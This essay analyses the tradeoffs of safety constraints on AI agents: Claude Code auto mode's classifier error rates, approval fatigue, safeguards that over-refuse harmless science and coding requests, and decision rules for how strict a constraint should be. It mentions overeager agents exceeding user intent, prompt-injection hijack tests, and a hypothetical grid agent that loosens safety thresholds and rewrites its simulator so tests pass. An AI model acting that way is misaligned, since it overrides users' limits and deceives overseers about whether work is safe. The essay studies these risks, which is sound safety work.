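Developers who use coding agents in daily work often choose the safety constraints themselves and can switch off one they find annoying, whereas in a benchmark the researchers choose the constraint. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, so a mistake can delete work, leak a password or take down a live service. It is unusually well documented, because Anthropic has published error rates for its automatic checks and figures on how developers respond when the agent asks for permission.

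### Four settings and what they cost

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, compares four ways of running the agent.

| Setting | How it works | Main cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Ask each time | The agent asks before it runs a command or changes a file | Constant interruptions |
| Sandbox | Commands run freely in an area with limited access to files and the network | Setup for each new capability; work that needs wider access does not fit |
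| No checks | The agent acts freely | No protection |
| Auto mode | A classifier reviews the riskier actions and blocks those it judges dangerous | Some wrong blocks, some missed dangers, a little extra computation |

Claude Code asked for permission each time by default until August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans. By November, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

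Both the sandbox and auto mode greatly reduce interruptions. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude Code now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. For the sandbox, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) cite an Anthropic figure in *Measuring the Permission Gate* of 84% fewer permission requests, which would make the gaps between requests about six times as long. The two figures come from different measurements, so they don't show which setting interrupts less.

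### A fast check followed by a slow one

In auto mode, routine actions such as reading a file run immediately. For riskier actions, a language model first gives a quick yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to "err on the side of blocking". If this first check flags the action, the model reviews the same material with reasoning and makes the final decision. After a block, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. The agent goes back to asking for permission after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

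Anthropic measured over-blocking on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It measured missed violations on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went further than the user wanted, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Safe actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast check, then slow check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

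Auto mode blocks an action only if both checks flag it, so adding the slow check can only lower over-blocking and raise misses. The slow check helps because, going by the rates, it releases about 95% of the safe actions that the fast check flagged but only about 11% of the overeager ones. If it had released 95% of all flagged actions, over-blocking would have fallen just as far, but the system would have missed about 95% of the overeager actions.

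The arrangement also saves computation, since more than nine in ten safe actions never need the slow check. But it does not remove the tradeoff between over-blocking and missed violations. At a hypothetical rate of one dangerous action in 1,000, the slow check would prevent about 8,100 wrong blocks per 100,000 actions and let about ten more dangerous actions through.

The 17% figure is also imprecise, since it represents only about nine of 52 actions and is compatible with a true rate from roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample is missing dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

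If the remaining wrong blocks occur independently, a session with 100 safe actions under review has about a one in three chance of containing at least one. With the fast check alone, such a session would have eight or nine, and it would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 actions. Anthropic says a wrong block usually leads to a single retry, after which the agent tends to find another way. It doesn't report how many tasks fail because of a wrong block, which would measure the lost capability.

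What the classifier reads also affects how much it over-blocks. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to a bad decision, and tool output, where an attacker could hide instructions. In tests, a version that also left out the user's messages missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect of missing information in *Shall We Approve?*, where checkers that read only the text blocked both dangerous commands and their harmless counterparts.

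In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

### Approval fatigue

Asking users to approve each action protects them only if they read the requests, even though it seems the most cautious of the settings that let the agent work on real files. The tendency to stop reading after many requests is called approval fatigue. In March, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%.

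A perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if only 3% were bad, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are inattentive. Users seem to review some requests more carefully, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work. But they may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, which is rarely a reason to refuse a single command.

Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which the right answer was known. An outside research company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment. At one point in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were under evaluation but not what for. They stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier stopped 937, or 89%. The published overlap gives the full breakdown:

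| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If a company had kept asking people about everything the classifier allowed, it would have stopped six more commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. In this experiment, that human review would have taken a lot of time and added very little safety. People might pay more attention if the requests were rare, but the experiment did not test this.

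Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor result, because they stopped only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. After 50 or more requests, they stopped about 5%. They were working on unfamiliar projects with nothing of their own at risk, and developers may be more careful with their own code. The experiment also did not compare over-blocking, meaning how many safe commands the testers and the classifier each refused.

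The developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that it still missed 11% of the commands, and asks for more independent confirmation. Anthropic's own position depends on which reviewers auto mode is compared with. In March it wrote that auto mode was arguably a step back for someone who reviews every action carefully. The August study compares it with typical reviewers, and Anthropic still recommends checking high-stakes changes to live systems by hand.

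Many users had already stopped reviewing the agent's actions. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start with no checks, and 62% of users have used that setting or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting the agent run some shell commands without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Some of the unchecked sessions may run on disposable machines, where mistakes matter less. Even so, the old default often protected users much less than it appeared to, and any estimate of the harm it prevented has to account for the people who switched it off.

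### What users' choices can hide

In August, Anthropic also reported that among its team and enterprise customers, users of auto mode "ship about 25% more PRs". A PR, or pull request, is a set of code changes that a developer submits for others to review and merge. The report does not specify whether the figure counts submitted or merged PRs, or whether it compares different users or the same users over time.

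These users chose auto mode themselves. People who produce a lot of code have the most to gain from fewer interruptions, so they may have been more likely to switch. If they had already been submitting 20% more changes than other users before switching, the true effect of auto mode would be about 4%. The figure is consistent with the idea that constant requests slow people down, but it doesn't measure by how much.

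It would also measure something other than the effect of the classifier's conservatism, because the comparison group presumably included many people who approved actions by hand. The capability lost to the classifier is the difference between auto mode and no checks. Auto mode could beat manual approval by 25% and still fall short of an unchecked agent.

A better comparison would use the mid-August change that made auto mode the default on team plans but left it opt-in for enterprise customers. Anthropic could compare how much each group's output changed around that date, counting everyone in the group whether or not they used auto mode. This would remove much of the bias that comes from users choosing the mode themselves.

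The same bias affects a comparison of harm. Anthropic used a model to grade the damage in sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But manual sessions may have offered more opportunities for serious damage, because some users switch to manual approval when the work is dangerous. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who does this for live infrastructure.

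The percentages also depend on how many sessions the monitoring flags. Suppose manual mode and auto mode each have 1,000 sessions, three of them seriously harmful. If the monitoring flags 50 manual sessions and 125 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates are 6% and 2.4%, although harm is equally common in both modes. Calculating the rate over all sessions, instead of only flagged ones, would avoid this problem.

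About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May included a block, according to its own data. Both of Anthropic's August articles present this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't show whether the blocks were mostly correct or mostly mistaken. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of safe actions, a session with only 26 safe actions under review would have a 10% chance of a wrong block, so mistakes could account for most of Gusto's figure.

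### Much higher error rates on ambiguous requests

Ji and colleagues tested auto mode independently in April 2026. They wrote 128 system administration requests, such as cancelling old jobs on a shared computer or restarting a faulty service. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many items they covered and how much was at stake. For each request, a fixed policy determined what the agent was allowed to change. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 were unsafe.

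| Sample | Safe actions blocked | Unsafe actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's employees | 0.4% | 17% |
| Stress test, all 253 actions | 19.8% | 81.0% |
| Stress test, 160 actions that the classifier reviewed | 31.9% | 70.3% |

Ji and colleagues say that their rates do not contradict Anthropic's because the samples are so different. Anthropic measured over-blocking on ordinary work, most of which is plainly harmless. For the stress test, Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so that safe actions resembled dangerous ones. The same classifier could produce both over-blocking rates. If 1% of ordinary actions were as ambiguous as those in the stress test and the classifier wrongly blocked 31.9% of them, those errors would account for about 0.3 percentage points of the 0.4% that Anthropic measured.

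An average over ordinary work can therefore hide a large loss in one kind of task. A developer who mostly edits code may hardly notice the classifier, while an administrator who restarts live services all day could find the agent much less useful.

The stress test is also limited because it used one model and ran each request once. A language model classified which actions were safe, and a human checker agreed with 44 of 50 classifications.

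The classifier became stricter when more was at stake. Over-blocking rose from 9.2% for low-impact targets to 34.8% for high-impact ones, while missed violations fell from 88.1% to 74.7%. The added strictness stopped a lot of safe work for a modest gain in violations caught, although greater strictness makes sense where mistakes do more damage. Ji and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm risky actions instead of refusing them. This would take up users' attention, but if such requests were rare, users might consider them more carefully than routine ones.

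Over-blocking did not reduce the number of tasks that the agent completed safely. The agent safely completed 38 of the 128 tasks with no checks and 42 in auto mode. Restarting services showed the clearest gain, from 14 to 19 of 32 tasks, but also had 13 of the 22 wrong blocks. This is partly because the agent retried blocked commands, so a single obstacle could count as several blocks. With one run per task, the overall difference of four tasks may be due to chance.

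Anthropic has since changed the classifier in response to tests with artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. The main change was to give the classifier more information about the environment it protects. The miss rate on the artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic does not report whether over-blocking changed, so it is unclear whether the classifier became more accurate or only stricter.

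In a separate test, the company Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack agents running on three recent Claude models in auto mode, using hidden instructions, and none succeeded. However, such attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models even with no checks. The classifier therefore had almost no successful attacks to prevent, so the test shows little about how much its strictness helps.

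### Builders who put performance first

Like the users who switch off the checks, some developers of coding agents choose to go without safeguards. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers from 12 organizations and surveyed 80. Some interviewees said their teams were reluctant to add safeguards that might limit performance, even though they knew the risks. One said they ran "with our eyes closed" for efficiency and dealt with problems as they occurred. Another described a system with several thousand subordinate agents that lost track of their instructions and deleted a user's home directory.

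In the survey, 80.8% rated it effective to enforce high-risk limits outside the model's written instructions, for example through sandboxes, restricted access or human authorization, so the reluctance does not seem to come from a belief that safeguards fail. The interviews don't show how common the reluctance is, since 15 of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies and all were describing their own projects. No one measured how much the missing safeguards would have reduced performance, so these teams may have been avoiding a small or nonexistent loss, as in the earlier experiments where exact checks did not lower task completion.

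Interviewees also said that rules and workflows built around an older model's weaknesses can hold back a stronger one. The same could happen with safety rules. If a team bans an agent from editing a database because the current model makes mistakes there, the team loses little useful work. Once a better model could do the job safely, the team would lose much more useful work under the same ban.

The interviews give another reason to be cautious about the 25% increase in code changes. At one organization, AI-generated code grew from about four million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month, and an interviewee there could not say what the extra code was worth. Other interviewees described a growing backlog of changes waiting for review. If auto mode adds to such a backlog, the extra review work for other developers offsets part of the time it saves.

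### Intended and collateral loss

Developers can also limit a model's abilities directly, which makes it necessary to separate the intended loss, the drop in the ability the developer set out to limit, from the collateral loss, the drop in the model's other abilities.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published a rare measurement of intended loss of capability for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data because it planned to let anyone download the model and could not recall it afterward. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the released version solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material.

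The intended loss was therefore 9.5 percentage points. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% of the tasks, so the cuts removed only about a sixth of the gain the new model would otherwise have made. This is a weak safety measure, since the released model still solves four tasks in five.

The collateral loss is unknown because neither Constantin nor Maier gives a score for the version without the cuts. Moonshot kept general coding tasks in the training data (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, which is within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but it could still have lost several points because of the cuts.

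Deliberately reducing a model's hacking skill may also hurt harmless users. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, such as teams that check old code for security flaws. A model that is worse at exploiting flaws may also be worse at this work, and both losses would count as success on a test of hacking skill.

Collateral loss is easier to see with Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model whose safeguards block certain requests about cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic calls the safeguards "deliberately conservative" and says harmless technical work sometimes triggers them. Users can have the blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead.

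*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports results from the testing company Vals AI that allow an estimate of how often safeguards stop harmless requests, in this case the graduate-level science questions of the GPQA Diamond test. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. The 37.6-point difference is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly. Opus 4.8 may also have got some of the refused questions wrong, so the safeguards must have stopped between 37.6% and 44.4% of the test.

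Falling back on a second model removed most of this loss. With Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions, the score was 6.8 points below perfect, so the safeguards lowered it by at most that much. The loss was also concentrated in a few subjects. On the Vals Index, which combines many kinds of work, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. The effect on everyday requests is probably much closer to this small change than to the result for science questions, though a benchmark can't replace a count of real requests.

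Any such rate also goes out of date quickly. The anonymous *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* notes that Anthropic can adjust the safeguards without changing the model. In September 2026, Anthropic listed biology among the categories with the fewest false alarms. It therefore charges for biology requests that the safeguards block before the model answers, even when the request is harmless.

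According to the software company Waxell, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0 with its normal safeguards. Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with the safeguards that Anthropic applies to trusted customers, scored 60.9%. The stricter safeguards lowered the score by 5.1 points, or about 8%. How much of this loss is collateral depends on how often the safeguards blocked harmless tasks, such as repairing an ordinary program, rather than tasks they are meant to block, such as writing an attack tool.

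## How strict a constraint is worth having

When a designer tightens a constraint, the agent does less harm and usually less useful work, and at some point the exchange stops being worthwhile. The marginal rule finds that point one step at a time: tighten while the expected harm avoided exceeds the performance lost. Let p be the chance of a violation, H the harm a violation does and V the value of the agent's work, with H and V in the same units. A step is worth taking if

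(fall in p) × H > fall in V.

Dividing both sides by the fall in p gives the break-even harm, the smallest H at which the step is worth taking. Designers seldom know H exactly, but they can often tell whether it is above or below a given break-even value.

### The knapsack, step by step

The figures for the rule come from Bertsimas and Sim's knapsack results for 200 items of uncertain weight. The table shows losses and harms relative to the value of the plan that ignores uncertainty.

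| Γ | Bound on the chance of a violation | Value lost in this step | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 to 14.1 | 44.9% to 17.6% | 0.50% | 0.02 |
| 14.1 to 25.5 | 17.6% to 4.2% | 0.46% | 0.03 |
| 25.5 to 36.8 | 4.2% to 0.57% | 0.45% | 0.12 |
| 36.8 to 48.1 | 0.57% to 0.044% | 0.44% | 0.8 |
| 48.1 to 59.4 | 0.044% to 0.0018% | 0.45% | 11 |
| 59.4 to 70.7 | 0.0018% to 0.00004% | 0.43% | 240 |
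| 70.7 to 82.0 | 0.00004% to 0.0000005% | 0.43% | 10,500 |

Raising Γ from 25.5 to 36.8 is worthwhile if the harm from a violation exceeds about 12% of the plan's total value. Each later increase sacrifices about as much value but reduces the risk of a violation much less than the one before, so the last increase is worthwhile only if the harm exceeds 10,500 times the plan's total value.

Because the break-even harm rises so fast, a rough estimate of H is enough to choose Γ here. It is also safer to overestimate H than to underestimate it. For example, a planner might not know whether the harm from a violation would be 1 or 100 times the total value. Choosing Γ = 59.4 instead of 48.1 would leave the planner worse off by 0.4% of total value if the harm is 1, and better off by 3.7% if it is 100.

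These figures treat the bound as the true probability, which can be far lower. If the errors of 200 similar items are spread evenly across their ranges, the chance of a violation at Γ = 25.5 is about 0.09%. Raising Γ to 36.8 then removes very little risk, and the break-even harm is about 5 times the total value rather than 12% of it. A planner who relies on a loose bound will overestimate the benefit of this increase. If the errors share a cause, the true probability can be far above the bound.

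The tradeoff in the knapsack problem is also unusually smooth. In the portfolio example, the expected return held steady and then dropped suddenly, and in PILOT4 nearly any protection worsened the objective by about 7%. In problems like these, a planner should add up lost value and expected harm at every setting, because a step that fails the test may be followed by one that passes easily.

The rule also applies to learned guardrails. In Claude Code's auto mode, if one action in 1,000 is dangerous, removing the slow second check would be worthwhile only if one dangerous action did more harm than about 800 wrong blocks. A wrong block usually causes a single retry, so removing the check might well be worthwhile for an agent with access to a company's live database.

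### Pricing harm or limiting it

The marginal rule is cost-benefit analysis carried out in small steps, and the best argument for it is consistency. A company might give up $1,000 of work per leak avoided in its email agent but refuse to give up $10 of work per leak avoided in its coding agent. It could have fewer leaks and lose less work by loosening the email agent's constraint and tightening the coding agent's.

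The rule needs estimates of how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, and for a disaster both are guesses. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public risk assessment, argues that this is normal. The engineers who worried about the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials either, and people who cannot avoid a choice have to work with rough expert estimates. The essay also addresses the objection, known as Pascal's mugging, that if tiny probabilities count, a large enough claimed harm could rule out almost anything. It responds that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny.

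That reply may hold for AI development as a whole, but not for a guardrail that judges one email at a time. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) has a better answer for this case. There is no plausible way that dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the expected losses cancel. A guardrail can ignore an imagined catastrophe on the same grounds, unless someone can describe how the email would cause it.

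Many designers avoid deciding how much performance to give up for a given reduction in harm. They fix a risk limit first, then get as much performance as they can within it. Optimization theorists call this a chance constraint, and the risk threshold τ works the same way. A limit is easy to audit. It also protects people who bear the risk without sharing the benefit, such as customers whose data an agent handles, because it does not loosen when the agent's work becomes more profitable. The drawback is that a fixed limit ignores how much performance each gain in safety takes away. Designers have no reason under this rule to go below the limit when doing so would barely reduce performance, and they cannot relax it when the last small gain in safety eliminates nearly all performance.

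### Gross disproportion

British law on workplace safety combines the two ideas. Companies must reduce risks "as low as is reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE, the Health and Safety Executive, which enforces the law, takes the test from a 1949 court case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice "in money, time or trouble", and could leave a measure out only if the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), written for British pipeline operators, puts this as a formula. A company may reject a measure if

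costs / benefits > disproportion factor.

With a factor of 1, this is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A larger factor favours safety. HSE has no formula for the factor, but its rules of thumb are up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. In its slides, UKOPA (2006) suggests that the factor is rarely above about 30. It also sorts risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable regions, so the test works alongside fixed limits.

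Much of this would apply to AI agents. HSE counts lost productivity as a cost, such as when a guard makes a machine less efficient, but it does not consider whether a particular company can afford the measure. It intends its ALARP guidance for unusual activities without established good practice, and for work that could cause a disaster. A strong argument for the factor is that the company doing the sums also pays for the measure, so its errors are likely to favour doing less.

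The choice of baseline can matter more than the factor. HSE has companies compare each option with the present situation, then adopt the one with the lowest remaining risk whose cost is not grossly disproportionate. Suppose Γ in the knapsack is now 25.5 and a violation would lose as much value as the whole plan is worth. Full protection would give up another 4.4% of value and remove a 4.2% risk. The loss is only 1.06 times the benefit, so the rule, read literally, requires full protection. But raising Γ to 48.1 removes nearly all of that risk and gives up only 0.9% of value, while going from there to full protection gives up 81 times what it saves. If a large change is judged only as a whole, its useful part can justify the rest. A designer can avoid this by testing each step separately.

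### Fixing the acceptable loss

A designer can also start from the other side, by deciding how much performance to give up and then buying as much protection as that allows. Long, Sim and Zhou (2021), in *Robust Satisficing*, turn this into an optimization problem. The planner sets a target cost T, somewhat above the lowest average cost achievable on past data, and looks for the plan with the smallest k such that

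expected cost under P − T ≤ k × (distance of P from the data)

for every possible probability distribution P. The number k measures the plan's fragility, meaning how quickly its costs can overshoot the target as the world departs from the data.

Ordinary robust optimization keeps losses within a limit everywhere inside its uncertainty set but sets no limit outside it. Long and colleagues point out that robust satisficing accepts some extra loss inside the set to limit severe losses beyond it. In one of their examples, here with invented numbers, ten sites normally need no spare parts, but each could need up to ten. A part costs 1 if the planner orders it in advance and 2 in an emergency. A robust planner who assumes that total demand will be at most 40 orders nothing, because all the demand could come from four sites, leaving any parts at the other six unused. A robust satisficing planner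 with a target cost of 50 sends five parts to every site.

| Parts needed | Cost, robust plan | Cost, robust satisficing plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 |
| 40, at four sites | 80 | 90 |
| 100, ten at every site | 200 | 150 |

The best argument for this approach is that people understand its input. A manager who has no opinion about whether Γ should be 30 or 60 can probably say whether a 2% loss is acceptable. In tests on a portfolio and an inventory-ordering network, Long and colleagues also found that their plans did better on new data.

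Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, examine satisficing as a rule for long-term policy when there are no reliable probabilities. They ask whether the rule seems plausible only because people have probabilities in mind anyway. The same worry applies to k, because allowing larger losses in worlds further from the data makes most sense if those worlds are less likely.

### When a violation is a catastrophe

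The table shows which of the earlier table's settings simple versions of the four rules choose for the knapsack. In the first case, a violation does as much harm as the plan is worth, and in the second, it does 1,000 times as much. The figures in brackets are the value lost.

| Rule | Γ if the harm is 1 | Γ if the harm is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | 48.1 (2.0%) | 70.7 (2.9%) |
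| Risk limit of 1% | 36.8 (1.5%) | 36.8 (1.5%) |
| Gross disproportion, factor of 30, step by step | 59.4 (2.4%) | 82.0 (3.3%) |
| Acceptable loss of 2% | 48.1 (2.0%) | 48.1 (2.0%) |

The fixed limit does worst with the larger harm, where it leaves an expected harm of up to 5.7 times the plan's value, and the planner would do better to abandon the plan. The fixed loss has a milder version of the same weakness, because the designer accepts a 2% loss whether a violation means a late parcel or a blackout. With either rule, the designer has to decide again whenever the stakes change.

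The other two rules adjust to the stakes, but they depend on accurate probabilities. A disproportion factor of 10 or 30 can make up for a tenfold error in the estimated risk, but not a thousandfold one. HSE notes that the greatest uncertainties usually concern unlikely events with severe consequences, which is where designers would rely on the factor most. HSE wants the test to give extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, but it counts dread of irreversible effects only where regulations or official guidance provide for it.

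Small risks of irreversible harm from each action add up over a long deployment, as they did for the exploding bandit. Making a rule too loose is also harder to undo than making it too strict, because a company can loosen a strict rule later but cannot recall a leaked secret. This favours starting with a strict rule and loosening it as evidence comes in, as long as the strict rule lets the agent do enough to produce that evidence.

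For catastrophic harm, combining a fixed limit with step-by-step cost-benefit analysis below that limit seems better than using any of the four rules alone. The limit has to apply to the whole deployment and shrink as the possible harm grows. The practical difficulty is showing that an agent meets a very low limit.

### The risk that the model is wrong

A calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord and colleagues write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, so that

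P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the report is flawed, and in that case one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe, the overall risk is just over one in a million. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the report is flawed, so cutting its estimate to one in a trillion would hardly change the total. When the estimated risk is already far below the chance of model error, lowering it further adds little protection. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a physicist's estimate of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ for the risk of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, which is much smaller than any reasonable estimate of the chance that the physics behind it is mistaken.

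One in 1,000 is not a pessimistic guess for the chance that a safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. They also describe a safety argument for an earlier American collider that bounded the risk at two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw. The collider ran for five years before two researchers noticed an actual flaw in the argument. Correcting it lowered the risk estimate, but nobody could have known that in advance.

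The office agent from the section on linear optimization shows how this affects the choice of Γ. It buys 200 items whose prices can each be off by $1. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the prices are not independent, because the items come from five suppliers that each move all their prices together.

| Reserve | Risk if independent (bound) | Risk with five suppliers | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
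| $33.90 | 1% | 50% | 1.5% |
| $59.40 | 0.0018% | 18.8% | 0.19% |
| $82.00 | 0.0000005% | 18.8% | 0.19% |
| $120.00 | practically zero | 3.1% | 0.03% |

Raising the reserve from $59.40 to $82 cuts the calculated risk by a factor of more than 3,000 but the overall risk by only about 1%. Raising it to $120 cuts the overall risk much more, because that is enough to cover price increases from four of the five suppliers. Once the calculated risk is smaller than the chance that the model is wrong, a stricter constraint is useful only if it also helps when the model is wrong. The designer has to ask how the model could fail and test the constraint against those failures, since the calculated risk does not account for them.

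A second argument for safety that does not rely on the first also lowers the floor. If each argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Checks on AI agents are seldom that independent, as Yang's test of two language-model judges showed.

When the stakes are catastrophic, the floor can determine whether to go ahead at all. Purely for illustration, Ord and colleagues set a limit of 1,000 expected deaths for the Large Hadron Collider. The feared disaster would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive, so its probability had to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the chance that the safety argument was flawed was only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be under 0.15%, and they saw no good basis for such confidence.

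One objection is that a flawed argument could just as well have overstated the risk. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is extremely low, practically any other value is higher. They add that even if there is a 90% chance that their own method is wrong, the one-in-a-billion estimate still rises to about one in ten million.

### Constraints that people switch off

The rules so far assume that a constraint stays in place. But a costly constraint gives people a reason to remove it, as many Claude Code users did with permission requests. If a share q of users opt out, the overall risk is

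(1 − q) × protected risk + q × unprotected risk.

Suppose the unprotected risk is 1%. These numbers are invented.

| Rule | Risk when on | Users who opt out | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.01% | 25% | 0.26% |
| Milder | 0.1% | 5% | 0.145% |

The strict rule is ten times as safe as the milder one for users who keep it, but its overall risk is nearly twice as high. Making the strict rule perfect would lower its overall risk only to 0.25%. Even without that improvement, it would be safer overall than the milder rule if fewer than about 14% of users opted out, so reducing opt-outs is worth more here than making the rule stricter.

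The result depends on who opts out. If those users mostly work on disposable machines, their unprotected risk might be 0.2% instead of 1%. The overall risk is then 0.06% under the strict rule and 0.105% under the milder one, so the strict rule is safer after all. A company that knows only how many users have switched off a check cannot tell which rule is safer.

Developers face the same temptation as users. The "alignment tax" is the extra cost of making an AI system do what people intend, including lost performance. According to Wiktionary, the term's first recorded use is in a 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. The worry is that someone will skip safety work to avoid the tax. According to LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, nobody would have a reason to deploy an unaligned system if there were no tax.

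In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who then led safety work at OpenAI, divides the tax on aligning an AI system into lost performance, development effort and delay. He suggests measuring lost performance by the extra computation needed to recover it, so if an agent has to make every attempt twice to do as well as before, the tax is 100%. He argues that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which had stricter safeguards than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less use, though he notes that the products differed in other ways.

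How large a tax people will accept depends heavily on what the system is used for. For AI systems that do safety research, Leike thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable. If such research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget without the tax, a 1,000% tax would raise that share to only 11%. A higher tax would probably be acceptable for a bank's agent with access to customer accounts than for a tool that makes pictures, because the agent's mistakes would also harm the bank's customers.

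The EA Forum's *Alignment tax* describes Christiano's distinction between getting people to accept the tax, for example through coordination, and reducing it. A rule that binds every competitor removes the advantage of skipping the safety work. HSE refuses to consider a company's finances for a similar reason, so that companies compete on equal terms. The tax can also be negative, in which case nobody has a reason to switch off the safeguard. Leike reports that most OpenAI customers preferred InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, to similar-sized models without that training.

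### When limits raise the value obtained

So far, less capable agents have been less valuable, apart from the harm avoided. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study agents for which this is not true. Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so the agent maximizes a proxy, a score that only approximates it. One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains software for an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on passing simulated tests. A very capable agent could loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then change the simulator so that the tests still pass. Its score would improve while the risk of a serious blackout grew.

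In an invented example, an agent chooses among 1,000 plans. 500 are useless, with a score and a true value of 0, and 499 are good, with a score and a true value of 1. The last plan exploits a loophole and has a score of 2 but a true value of −10. The agent chooses each plan with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score), where λ is the optimization pressure. It chooses at random when λ is 0 and favours high scores more strongly as λ rises.

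| Optimization pressure λ | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.55 |
| 5 | −1.5 |
| No limit | −10 |

A limit near λ = 2 yields more value than random choice or full optimization. Marklund and colleagues call this pattern Goldilocks' Law. Their theorem starts from the best policies someone could choose knowing nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes, such as that of an untrained robot that falls over and lies still. If these policies sometimes differ in true value, and there are finitely many policies and outcomes, some proxy and some positive λ will do better than choosing among them at random. This holds no matter how little information the proxy contains about what the designer wants.

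The proof covers only the start of the curve. At λ = 0, the true value rises at a rate equal to the average covariance between the proxy score and the true value across the starting policies. Marklund and colleagues use a proxy that equals a small multiple of the true reward plus independent noise, which makes this covariance positive. If a proxy's errors systematically favour harmful policies, the covariance can be negative, and then even slight optimization lowers the true value.

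The theorem therefore does not show that limiting a particular agent would be worthwhile. It guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but that proxy may not be the one a company uses, and the gain may be tiny. It gives no way to find the best λ. It also compares the limited agent with a harmless but useless one, whereas a company would want a comparison with its current agent.

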